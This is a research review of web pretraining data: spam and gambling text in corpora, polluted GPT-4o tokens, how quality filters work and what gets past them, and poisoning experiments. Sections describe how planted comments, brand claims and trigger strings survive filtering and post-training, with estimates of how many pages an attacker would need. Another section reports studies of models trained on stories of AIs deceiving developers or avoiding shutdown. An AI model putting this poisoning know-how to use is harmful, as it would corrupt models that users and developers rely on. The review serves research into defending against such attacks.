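Gambling promotion is a particular problem in some languages. Oepen and colleagues listed the five most common phrases of each length from one to five words, leaving out phrases that begin or end with a function word such as "the". The Indonesian lists included "slot online", with 33 million occurrences, and "judi online" (online gambling), with 24 million. The betting brand "mostbet" appeared 20 million times in the North Azerbaijani text and was one of its five most common words. Betting phrases were also among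 the most common in Dutch, Slovene, Khmer and Javanese. All this text remained after they had removed near-duplicates from these languages.

Phrase counts can't be turned into page counts, because spam pages repeat the same phrases. In the Spanish data, the word "prostitutas" occurs 549 million times in 725 million documents, yet Spanish speakers who read a random sample put the share of pornographic pages at no more than 1%. If all the occurrences came from that 1%, each page would contain the word about 75 times on average. Some probably came from escort listings that the readers did not count as pornography, but a small share of very repetitive pages can still put a phrase at the top of a list. The Indonesian figures therefore do not mean that most Indonesian pages promote gambling.

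Human readers can judge a page as a whole. For 23 languages, Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers inspect an average of 348 documents each and mark "unnatural" text, such as word lists for search engines, pages that were mostly boilerplate, and obvious machine translation. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of unnatural text was 0–5% for English, 10–21% for French, 13–23% for Japanese and 24–30% for Czech.

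The Czech figure is less precise than its published range suggests. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%, but the range accounts only for chance in the choice of documents, not for disagreement about what counts as unnatural. In Slovak, which had nearly the same share of informational persuasion as Czech, the range was only 4–9%. The difference between the two languages could reflect the readers as much as the text.

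How a crawler chooses pages also affects how much junk it collects. Burchell and colleagues inspected HPLT version 2 in a similar way, covering 22 languages and taking equal samples from older and newer crawls by the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. On average, about 10% of the text was unnatural, but the rate in the newer Common Crawl pages was roughly half that in the other three groups. They suggest this is because Common Crawl began prioritising sites in 2017 that many others link to, directly or through short chains of links. A figure from one crawl may therefore be wrong for another, even before developers filter the text.

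### Tokens as evidence about undisclosed data

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens into which its software splits text. Developers often build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The software counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the intended size.

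Suppose a sample contains "slot" five times, "slow" twice and "lot" once. The most common pair is "l" and "o", which occurs eight times, so the first new token is "lo". The next most common pair is "s" and "lo", which occurs seven times and becomes "slo". Then "slo" and "t", which occur together five times, become "slot". "Slow" would get its own token later, or not at all if the vocabulary were already full. Frequent strings therefore get their own tokens, and the most frequent ones usually get the lowest numbers.

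In English, the software normally splits text at spaces before merging characters into tokens, so a token rarely covers more than one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become a token if it is common enough. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longer Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography and gambling sites.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined all of GPT-4o's roughly 1,660 Chinese tokens with more than two characters. The labellers were twelve native speakers, including six experts with doctorates in fields such as linguistics, sociology and computer science. When unsure of a phrase, they searched for it on Google and checked whether at least three of the first five results involved gambling or pornography. They judged 773 tokens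 (46.6%) to be polluted.

| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |

The gambling tokens include the names of lotteries and of a Philippines-based betting site that advertises heavily to people in mainland China. OpenAI used the same vocabulary for later models, including GPT-4.5, o3 and, as of August 2025, GPT-5.

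A list of long tokens will contain a larger proportion of spam than the text it came from, because a phrase becomes a token only if it recurs in exactly the same form. Gambling pages repeat brand names and slogans word for word, while a news report and a novel may have few long phrases in common. The list is therefore not evidence that nearly half of the Chinese training text was polluted.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector to search the vocabularies of other models. It found 48 polluted tokens in recent versions of Qwen (1.0% of the long Chinese tokens) and 17 in DeepSeek-V3 (0.2%). The human experts labelled the vocabulary of the older GPT-4 and found none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's Chinese data may have been cleaner, but a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens can contain only a few polluted ones. Llama 3, for example, has only about 104 long Chinese tokens,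 six of them polluted.

The labels also depend on a very broad definition of pollution, which covers anything undesirable, uncommon or useless. In DeepSeek's vocabulary, the detector marked the ordinary Chinese expressions for "sexual disease" and "play game" as polluted. GPT-4o's online video category includes "watch online" and "free video". The 459 gambling tokens are therefore better evidence of low-quality commercial text than all 773 tokens labelled as polluted.

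### From a token's number to its frequency

Zhang and colleagues then tried to estimate how often a phrase occurred in the training data from its token number alone. They started from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. Token numbers follow a similar order because byte-pair encoding merges common pairs first.

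To find the exact relationship, they built vocabularies from open corpora and counted how often each token occurred. They plotted frequency against token number, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted lines of this form:

F(i) = e^a × i^b

Here F(i) is the estimated frequency of token number i, and a and b are constants taken from the open corpora, with b negative. The points form a broad band, so Zhang and colleagues fitted one line through the middle, with half the points on each side, and two more lines near the edges. They also derived limits from the way the method works, since a token cannot occur more often than any of its parts or less often than a longer token that contains it. In the small example, "slo" occurs seven times, which is no more than "lo" and no fewer than "slot".

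The estimates carried over fairly well from one corpus to another. When Zhang and colleagues used one of four open corpora to predict token frequencies in another, at least 96% of the true frequencies fell between the outer lines in most cases. For Dolma, which has a wider spread, only 60–69% did. The outer lines are far enough apart to include nearly all the tokens in the original corpus, so this test can't show that an estimate for a single token is precise.

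Zhang and colleagues put the method to a more demanding test on mC4, a multilingual web corpus that anyone can examine. They estimated each polluted token's frequency from the middle line, multiplied it by the token's length, and divided the sum of these products by the same sum for all Chinese tokens. They estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, but checking the tokens in the corpus itself gave the true figure of 2.14%. The method got the order of magnitude right but overestimated the pollution by almost half, and it was less accurate at dividing the pollution into categories.

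Both figures count the polluted phrases, not the pages around them. One page in mC4 was mostly ordinary news, but somebody had filled the top and bottom with gambling terms, including one lottery name that appeared 67 times. An audit by format or register would probably count this page as news, so page labels can miss gambling text that a search for phrases would find.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data comes from web pages containing the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. The name and three fragments of it are all GPT-4o tokens, and they chose it because the fragments occur almost only in that name. They used a formula to estimate from the name's token number, 185,946, that it makes up about 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then measured its share of the text on web pages that contain it, which was roughly 0.017%. Dividing the first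 figure by the second gives the 0.5% estimate.

To check this estimate, they mixed pages containing the name into *The Pile* at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary from the result. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, and the numbers for its fragments were also close. Rates well above or below 0.5% gave different numbers. However, the 0.5% in this test is a share of all the text in a mostly English collection, whereas the estimate is a share of the Chinese text alone. The match therefore supports the general method more than the exact figure.

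Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". This comparison is misleading. The greeting's token number, 188,633, is almost the same as the name's, so the formula should give both almost the same frequency. Most of the difference seems to come from weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

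Another problem is that a company may not build its vocabulary from the same text it uses to train the model. DeepSeek built its vocabulary from a 24-gigabyte sample, for example, and Qwen's developers added common Chinese words to an existing vocabulary. OpenAI may have built GPT-4o's vocabulary from a rough crawl and then filtered out much of the gambling text before training. In that case, the tokens would come from pages that the model rarely saw in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their estimate against OpenAI's data.

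### Why GPT-4o has trouble with these tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models understood the polluted phrases. They asked each model to explain a token and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the answer. GPT-4o explained 43.7% of polluted tokens correctly, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. When they asked it to repeat a token, it succeeded with 54.2% of polluted tokens and 96.0% of normal ones. Its incorrect responses included nonsense, unrelated text and other polluted phrases.

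They assume that the phrases were common in pretraining, where the model learned to associate them with one another, but rare in the later stages of training. Their evidence is the news page in mC4 where such phrases occurred together. The results would also fit a vocabulary built from unfiltered text and a model trained on filtered text. A model stores a separate set of numbers for each token. If a token hardly ever appears in training, its numbers stay close to their random starting values, and the model learns little about what the token means. In that case, the poor results would suggest that OpenAI removed much of the gambling text before pretraining.

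Either way, the model was trained too little on these tokens at some stage. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model whose vocabulary has no polluted tokens, splits the same phrases into shorter tokens. It repeated all of them correctly and explained 72.2%, compared with 86.1% of normal phrases. This gap of 14 points suggests that some of the phrases are obscure. GPT-4o's gap is 44 points, and the polluted tokens probably account for most of the difference.

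GPT-4o's responses to gambling phrases are not evidence that it is disposed to promote gambling or deceive people. A model that had learned to act like a casino promoter should be good at repeating casino slogans, but GPT-4o was unusually bad at it. The test also involved no customer to mislead and nothing to gain by doing so. When GPT-4o produced a different gambling phrase, it was responding to one the researchers had given it.

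A corpus audit can't show whether commercial text affects an assistant's behaviour. An audit usually counts each document once, but a developer may drop that document or use it several times in training. Even knowing what exact share of the training tokens is commercial text would not be enough to predict the effect, because some kinds of junk did far more harm than others in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

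## What quality filters remove and what gets through

Developers discard most of the pages they crawl, so the share of commercial text in a crawl may differ greatly from the share in the training data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about one in eighty of the web documents they started with. The filtering steps rely on signs such as length, repetition and vocabulary, which reveal some scam and spam pages but not others. None of the steps checks whether a page's claims are true.

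### Rules about addresses, layout and wording

Ettinger and colleagues took most of their rules from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an open competition in building training sets. The rules removed about 85% of the documents.

| Step | Share of starting documents removed |
|---|---|
| Banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% |
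| Repetition within the page | 12.5% |
| Too little left after line cleaning | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 2.4% |
| Too few sentences, or too many suspicious ones | 3.7% |

Each figure counts only documents that the earlier steps had left, so a different order would give different shares.

The address filter uses word lists from two earlier datasets, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. FineWeb's blocklist targets adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset built from FineWeb. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) mentions a list of gambling sites in a public collection of blocklists that schools use, although the paper uses the collection to filter adult content. An address filter can catch a well-known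 casino site if the developer has chosen a suitable list, but it will probably miss a scam shop that opened last week or the casino page on a former school's website.

Length rules remove fragments, including many very short advertisements. A later rule requires at least five sentences, so it would remove the four-sentence notice from the Halden Air refund desk, but real scam pages are often longer.

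Repetition rules work best against keyword lists and pages of product links. *GneissWeb* gives the thresholds for three similar rules in FineWeb. FineWeb removes a page if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, or if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation. An affiliate review of the AeroBlend blender written in ordinary paragraphs would pass all three.

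Line cleaning deletes lines that contain too many digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart" or "read more". The pipeline drops the whole page only if little text remains. On a fake shop's page, cleaning could remove the cart counter but leave the sales text, which would then look less like part of a shop.

The language filter keeps pages that a classifier rates as at least 65% likely to be English. It would remove the Indonesian betting pages found in the corpus audits, along with legitimate Indonesian pages.

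Ettinger and colleagues also used a rule aimed directly at SEO text, which they applied to PDFs but not web pages. They dropped a PDF if words associated with spam or search engine optimisation made up more than 0.4% of its text. Five such words in a 1,000-word document would be enough, so the rule might also remove a report about search-engine spam.

### What deduplication does to copied pages

Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates in three stages. The first deleted exact copies, about two-thirds of the remaining documents, and the second deleted near-copies. The third deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This should work well against the long copied descriptions on thin affiliate sites.

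Deduplication works less well against filler made from a template. To find near-copies, the software divides each page into overlapping sequences of five tokens. It then estimates what percentage of the distinct sequences across two pages appear on both. The target for a match is 80%.

If a publisher replaces "Leeds" with "York" throughout the sample about plumbers in Leeds, the two versions share only 6 of 40 distinct sequences, or 15%, counting words as tokens. The software could therefore keep all the versions for a hundred towns. It would catch a longer page that named the town only once or twice.

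### The quality classifier

Ettinger and colleagues next trained a classifier to separate good text from general web pages. Their examples of good text were mostly conversations with chatbots, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a chatbot's answer or a forum explanation more than a typical web page.

The refund desk's short commands would probably score badly. A fluent affiliate review that explains the differences between blenders could score well, especially if a chatbot wrote it. The classifier uses only the text, so it can't detect that nobody tested the blenders.

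Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into the 24 topics from *Organize the Web* and dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each, so each page was compared only with others on the same topic. A casino page, for example, stayed if it scored above the bottom 40% of pages under Games. The researchers did not label pages by format, so they could not remove Product Page or Spam / Ads as a group.

Keeping a fixed 60% of each topic works badly when a topic is mostly spam. If 70 of every 100 pages were spam, at most 30 of the 60 pages kept could be good, so at least half would be spam even if the classifier ranked every page correctly. The pipeline can also repeat the top-ranked 5% of a topic up to seven times, including any spam ranked there by mistake. However, the final mix gives much more weight to science and software than the crawl does, which probably reduces the share of commercial text.

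Filters that score whole pages also let through low-quality lines on acceptable pages. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025), a language model labelled such lines in 20,000 documents that had already passed FineWeb's filters. Small models trained on text without these lines scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and reached their target scores with up to 25% less data.

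### How often an added comment survives

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often text that outsiders add to a page would reach a training set. The researchers took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers, and processed the pages with the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. They did not post anything on real sites.

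They estimated the chance of inclusion as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the filters then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these three rates gives the share of crawled documents in which an inserted comment would get through, about 0.13%.

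Three sets of filters, applied in turn, left 5.5% of the pages. Rules about features such as address, length and repetition kept 28.8%, the language rules kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicate documents made no difference in this sample.

The 0.13% would be the result if someone added a comment to every page that has comments. It does not measure how much planted text is in training data now. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Some sites also have protections that a stored copy does not show.

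Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% figure for planted comments is a share of crawled pages, not of a filtered collection like Olmo 3's. Filters and deduplication remove most other pages too, so planted comments at this rate would make up more than 0.13% of the finished dataset.

The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the 5.5%. This makes sense because the filters assess whole documents and the inserted text averaged only 37.5 words, so a short comment on a good article passes or fails with the article. The estimate is therefore most relevant to spam attached to respectable pages, such as the gambling terms on the news page in mC4. A complete scam page has no good article around it, so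 its chance of passing could be quite different.

### Advertisements in the page and beside it

The advertisements a reader sees on a news site may never enter a training set. Advertising networks usually choose them by automatic auction when the reader's browser opens the page. Common Crawl stores the page's code without running the scripts that start the auction, so it saves only an empty slot.

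Graf and colleagues examined more than a million of these slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders. Almost all the others were signals they couldn't classify, and none held a text advertisement.

Some crawlers do run the scripts, as a browser would. When Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 pages with one, 76% of the slots contained a frame from another site. Browsers keep a frame's contents separate from the page's own text. Another 6% of the slots had text in the page itself, but it consisted of automatic topic suggestions and stray code, with nothing written by an advertiser.

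These figures leave out sponsored articles, affiliate links and advertisements that the site's owner places directly. Such text can be part of the page itself, and a crawler would store it with the rest. It would also store the blender review, the casino page and the refund desk, which consist entirely of sales text. A training set can therefore include an affiliate's praise for a blender but omit the labelled advertisement beside it.

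### Rewriting as a filter

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Planted claims in ordinary language that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in only about 1%. Models trained on such claims can come to favour the promoted brand.

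Rewriting may make a sales claim more harmful. The source-aware account depends on sales pages having a recognisable style. If a developer rewrites the blender review as an encyclopedia entry, the claim that the AeroBlend 500 is the best blender of 2026 may remain, but "Tap here for today's lowest price" probably won't. The model then has fewer cues linking the claim to advertising.

A page that looks like a Wikipedia article is more likely to pass a quality filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model restructure 100,000 FineWeb pages to look like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5–7% of pages fell below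 the usual threshold of 3 in their original form but passed after restructuring.

Some of this increase may be deserved, since a better organised page can be easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have changed the content despite its instructions. But the ratings that such classifiers learn from seem too generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

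### What developers tune filters for

Developers generally choose between filters by training a small model on the text each one keeps and comparing the models' test scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports such experiments, which guided the choice of text extraction, deduplication and filtering methods for a 15-trillion-token collection. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, contains the 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as most educational.

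Selecting pages for educational value probably removes much crude spam. It should also favour a consumer-protection page about refund fraud over a page used to commit it. But Idahl and colleagues note that a page can have a high educational score and still be heavily commercial. One example might be a long introduction to investing that ends by recommending a fraudulent fund.

It is also unclear how far these classifiers find good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that compare web pages with a reference set of supposedly high-quality text. An ideal classifier of this kind, trained on equal amounts of both, gives page x the score

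s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the page in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the web. A page that is three times as probable in the reference set scores 0.75, even if pages like it are rare there. Common sales phrases lower the score because they are typical of the web, while an unusual and well-written scam may avoid this penalty.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly selected pages. Accuracy on a set of school science questions generally improved, but with most reference sets the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference text. For two sets, strict selection led to worse predictions than no selection. The researchers conclude that the filters help mainly by removing typical low-quality web text, and that the selected pages do not closely resemble the reference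 set. This gives some reason to expect filtering to reduce crude spam, but not fluent spam.

What counts as quality also depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of pages that would most improve scores on each of two common benchmarks. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best mix had much more science and academic writing. For HellaSwag, it had more tutorials and more pages about hobbies and fashion. In another experiment, they matched the proportions of topics and formats selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter, but chose pages at random within each group. This produced 84% of the filter's average improvement across nine tests, so most of the benefit came from favouring certain kinds of page. The same procedure produced only 35% of the improvement from the *DataComp-LM* classifier, which seems to depend more on choosing particular pages within each kind.

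*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark questions to define quality. One of its two classifiers is trained to recognise web pages that resemble the training questions of nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. A page enters the dataset if either classifier scores it highly enough, and the researchers set the two thresholds by comparing benchmark results. Such a filter would remove a scam page because it doesn't resemble benchmark questions, so a scam page that does resemble them could get through.

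These benchmarks do not measure how a model treats people. The nine in *FLUX* cover knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and the 43 tasks that Ettinger and colleagues used to guide their choices for the base model cover mathematics, code, question answering and basic skills. Nait Saada and colleagues relied mostly on science questions. They also list RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, and some of its items pair a refusal with a harmful reply. Even RewardBench would not show whether a model invents a deadline to stop a hotel guest from cancelling. A higher benchmark score after filtering is therefore no evidence that the model has become more honest.

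Researchers can measure how a model behaves in a filtering experiment, as Korbak and colleagues did for toxicity. They could run a similar test for deception, starting with the models the FineWeb team trained to compare datasets, all of which it has published. These are base models, so researchers would first have to give each one the same post-training.

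## Pretraining experiments that change the mix of text

Researchers can test whether a kind of text makes a model less honest by training several models from scratch, varying how much of that text each one gets, and measuring how the models behave. Benchmark scores can't show this. Training is expensive, so the models are small by commercial standards, and researchers often train only one for each mix of text. The experiments with commercial text measured knowledge or brand preference. Others came closer to measuring conduct, but they used text about AI, offensive forum posts or unsafe web pages in general.

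### A model trained only on advertising

Myntti and colleagues trained one model on each of the nine registers they had counted, and others on narrower categories, such as news, or on mixtures of registers. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Where a register was too small, the researchers repeated some of its text. They then tested the models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science, general knowledge, physical objects and social situations.

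The model trained on informational persuasion, the register of advertisements and commercial sites, had an average accuracy of 39.3%, compared with 45.7% for a model trained on a random sample of the whole collection. Only the models trained on machine translation (37.4%) and on lyrics and poems (35.8%) did worse. All three scored below random guessing on ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions. The advertising model also improved more slowly, gaining 5.7 points on average between 2 billion and 100 billion training tokens, while the random-sample model gained 11.6.

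These tests measured only capability, and models trained on more honest kinds of text didn't consistently score higher. The news model scored 41.8%, not far above the advertising model, while the opinion model was among the best at 44.7%. Adding opinion text to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average from 46.6% to 47.5%, the highest in the study. The opinion register includes reviews, so it could easily contain reviews of products that nobody has tested.

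Every mixture left out the advertising register and outperformed the whole collection. The mixtures also left out lyrics and machine translation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving out advertisements.

The advertising model would be an extreme test of how training text affects conduct, because its text was almost entirely commercial. If it were as honest with the hotel guest as the other models after the same post-training, a few per cent of advertising in a normal training set would be less worrying. Myntti and colleagues did not post-train their models, so they could not test this. Such a test would also have to account for the model's limited knowledge, which could lead it to state a false deadline by mistake.

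### Planted brand preferences

Much affiliate spam claims that one product is better than another. Graf and colleagues tested whether such claims in pretraining data make a model favour the promoted brand. They used three comparisons: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

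The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each was trained on web text from the Olmo 3 data, with about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted claims made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The researchers then post-trained the models on example dialogues about safety and general chat that contained no planted claims.

To measure preference, they compared the probability of two answers that differed only in which company's name came where. A model counted as favouring Citroen on a question if

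P(answer preferring Citroen | question) > P(answer preferring Renault | question)

A model with no preference would score about 50% over many questions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size without planted claims. In the dialogue format, the planted text labelled its speakers as a user and an assistant. The unlabelled format was a question followed by an answer. The planted share was 0.1% for both formats.

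| Parameters | Dialogue format, base model | Dialogue format, after post-training | Unlabelled, base model | Unlabelled, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

The planted claims clearly changed the base models, raising the score from 52.5% to 71.5% at 1.3 billion parameters. After post-training, the difference was only 2.6 points for the dialogue format, and the unlabelled claims had no visible effect. With 20 test questions for each comparison, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Post-training removed more of the effect in the larger models, which gives some reason to expect little to remain in commercial assistants, although these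 are far larger than any model in the experiment.

The effect shrank by less than the dose. With a hundredth as much planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model still shifted by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after post-training. However, even the smallest dose repeated each text many times. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.001% share is about 520,000 tokens. Forty texts of about 50 tokens each total only about 2,000 tokens, so each must have appeared roughly 260 times. At the 0.1% dose, each would have appeared about 26,000 times. A large spam campaign might repeat a claim hundreds of times in the same words, but few would do so tens of thousands of times.

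Some of the drop after post-training may come from the way the researchers tested the models. They questioned each base model in the format of its planted text, but they questioned every post-trained model in a chat format. Under the source-aware account, a preference learned from plain web text should be weaker in a chat, and in the largest models it was. But in the two smallest models, the unlabelled claims had a stronger effect after post-training than the dialogues did, perhaps because small models are worse at keeping formats separate.

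A learned preference for Citroen is closer to a factual error than to a general tendency in behaviour. An assistant might recommend the AeroBlend 500 because hundreds of pages in its training data described it as the best blender, without tending to mislead people about anything else.

### Persistence and small amounts of planted text

Graf and colleagues took their three comparisons from an earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens. It included 50 factual errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and preferences between 50 pairs of competing products. Even after post-training on example dialogues and preference data, the models favoured the planted answers more than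 ordinary models did.

The same team also planted triggers, unusual strings meant to set off a particular behaviour when they appear in a prompt. One trigger made models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt that contained it. This effect survived post-training even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the tokens. Without the trigger, the models answered as coherently as ordinary models, so the gibberish was limited to the context in which it had occurred in training, as the source-aware account predicts.

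Another trigger, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after post-training. This may be because the post-training data contained many examples of refusing such requests. It probably contained none comparing printer brands, so a planted preference for one brand would last because no later example contradicted it. Post-training may also lack examples that contradict the behaviour of the fake refund agent, who lies only when someone has a card ready. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly, as they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

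It is hard to say why brand preferences lasted in the earlier experiment but mostly faded in the later one. The two teams used different post-training data, and Graf and colleagues did not train on preference data. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how well a planted preference lasted. Both teams' post-training was less extensive than a commercial assistant's, so the size of the effect in a deployed product is uncertain.

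Graf and colleagues also cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger, whatever the size of the model or its dataset. Graf and colleagues estimate that a planted comment would reach the training data from only about 0.13% of crawled pages, mainly because most pages have no comments. Someone would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in, which automated commenting software could do.

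If the number of documents matters more than their share, a filter that removes 99% of scam pages could still leave enough to have an effect. However, the planted documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while ordinary scam pages vary in their products, names and stories and aren't coordinated to teach a model one behaviour. A single campaign that posts the same fake phone number on thousands of sites would be more like the planted documents, and the most likely effect would be that the model memorises the number.

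### Text about how AI systems behave

The closest test of whether a kind of text changes an assistant's dispositions is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which varied the amount of training text about AI systems that behave well or badly. It did not test commercial text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called midtraining.

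The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other text to fill the gap. They also had language models write about 15 million documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. In half of the documents the AI acted as its developers would want, and in the other half it deceived them, sought power or avoided being shut down. They trained further models on ordinary web text plus one of these halves, which made up about 1% of the tokens.

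Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals their developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote matching training documents for 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503, to check whether any effect extended beyond the situations in those documents.

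All the models then received the same post-training on about two million example dialogues and more than 250,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on the questions with matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
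| Bad conduct added only in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad conduct added in a final stage of 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good conduct added only in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good conduct added in a final stage of 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Descriptions of good conduct had a large effect that post-training did not remove. They also helped on questions without matching documents, where the model trained on them made bad choices 9.6% of the time after post-training, compared with 29.2% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Training on these descriptions had therefore taught models more than the answers to particular questions.

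The effect of text about bad conduct depended heavily on when it was added. When the researchers added it throughout training, the post-trained model made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. When they added it late, the rate of bad choices was about ten percentage points higher, even though the late stages contained only about a tenth as much of this text. The pattern was the same on questions without matching documents, with 19.0% bad choices when the text was added throughout and 37.9% or 39.0% when it was added late.

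Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to documents about bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. This does not explain why the model given such documents throughout training began to make far fewer bad choices early in midtraining, when their share had not changed. They found no obvious error in the set-up, but they trained only one model for each condition, so the drop could be partly chance.

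If timing matters as much for scam text, a small amount in a late stage of training could affect an assistant more than a larger amount early on. Olmo 3's late-stage material included web text. Filters probably remove most crude spam from it, but a well-written investment scam might get through.

Scam pages may not affect a model the way these documents did. The documents described AI systems, and the researchers tested what the model expected an AI to do. On average, each question had about 2,800 documents that described a similar situation and explained the AI's choice. A scam page usually does not mention AI or explain the fraudster's reasoning. On the persona account, the refund desk's fake agent might still influence the Assistant because the two have similar jobs, but this experiment did not test for that indirect effect.

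An experiment with fiction suggests that indirect influence may be weak. Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, to include a kind and reliable AI companion, and added about 881 million tokens of these stories in midtraining. The stories reduced bad choices much less than the documents about high-stakes situations did. The researchers think one reason may be that much of a story describes plot and scenery, and little of it shows how the AI acts.

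The researchers also gave the models a personality questionnaire that included Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends. Among the base models, the one trained with descriptions of good conduct scored lower on this trait than the one trained with ordinary text. Post-training removed most of the differences in personality. A learned choice between two actions in a familiar kind of dilemma may therefore survive post-training better than a general tendency to manipulate, though a questionnaire is a poor measure of either.

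All these tests asked a model to pick an answer. A model that picks the honest answer when shown an honest and a dishonest one could still mislead a hotel guest in a conversation where nobody has mentioned honesty.

### Whether removing bad text can backfire

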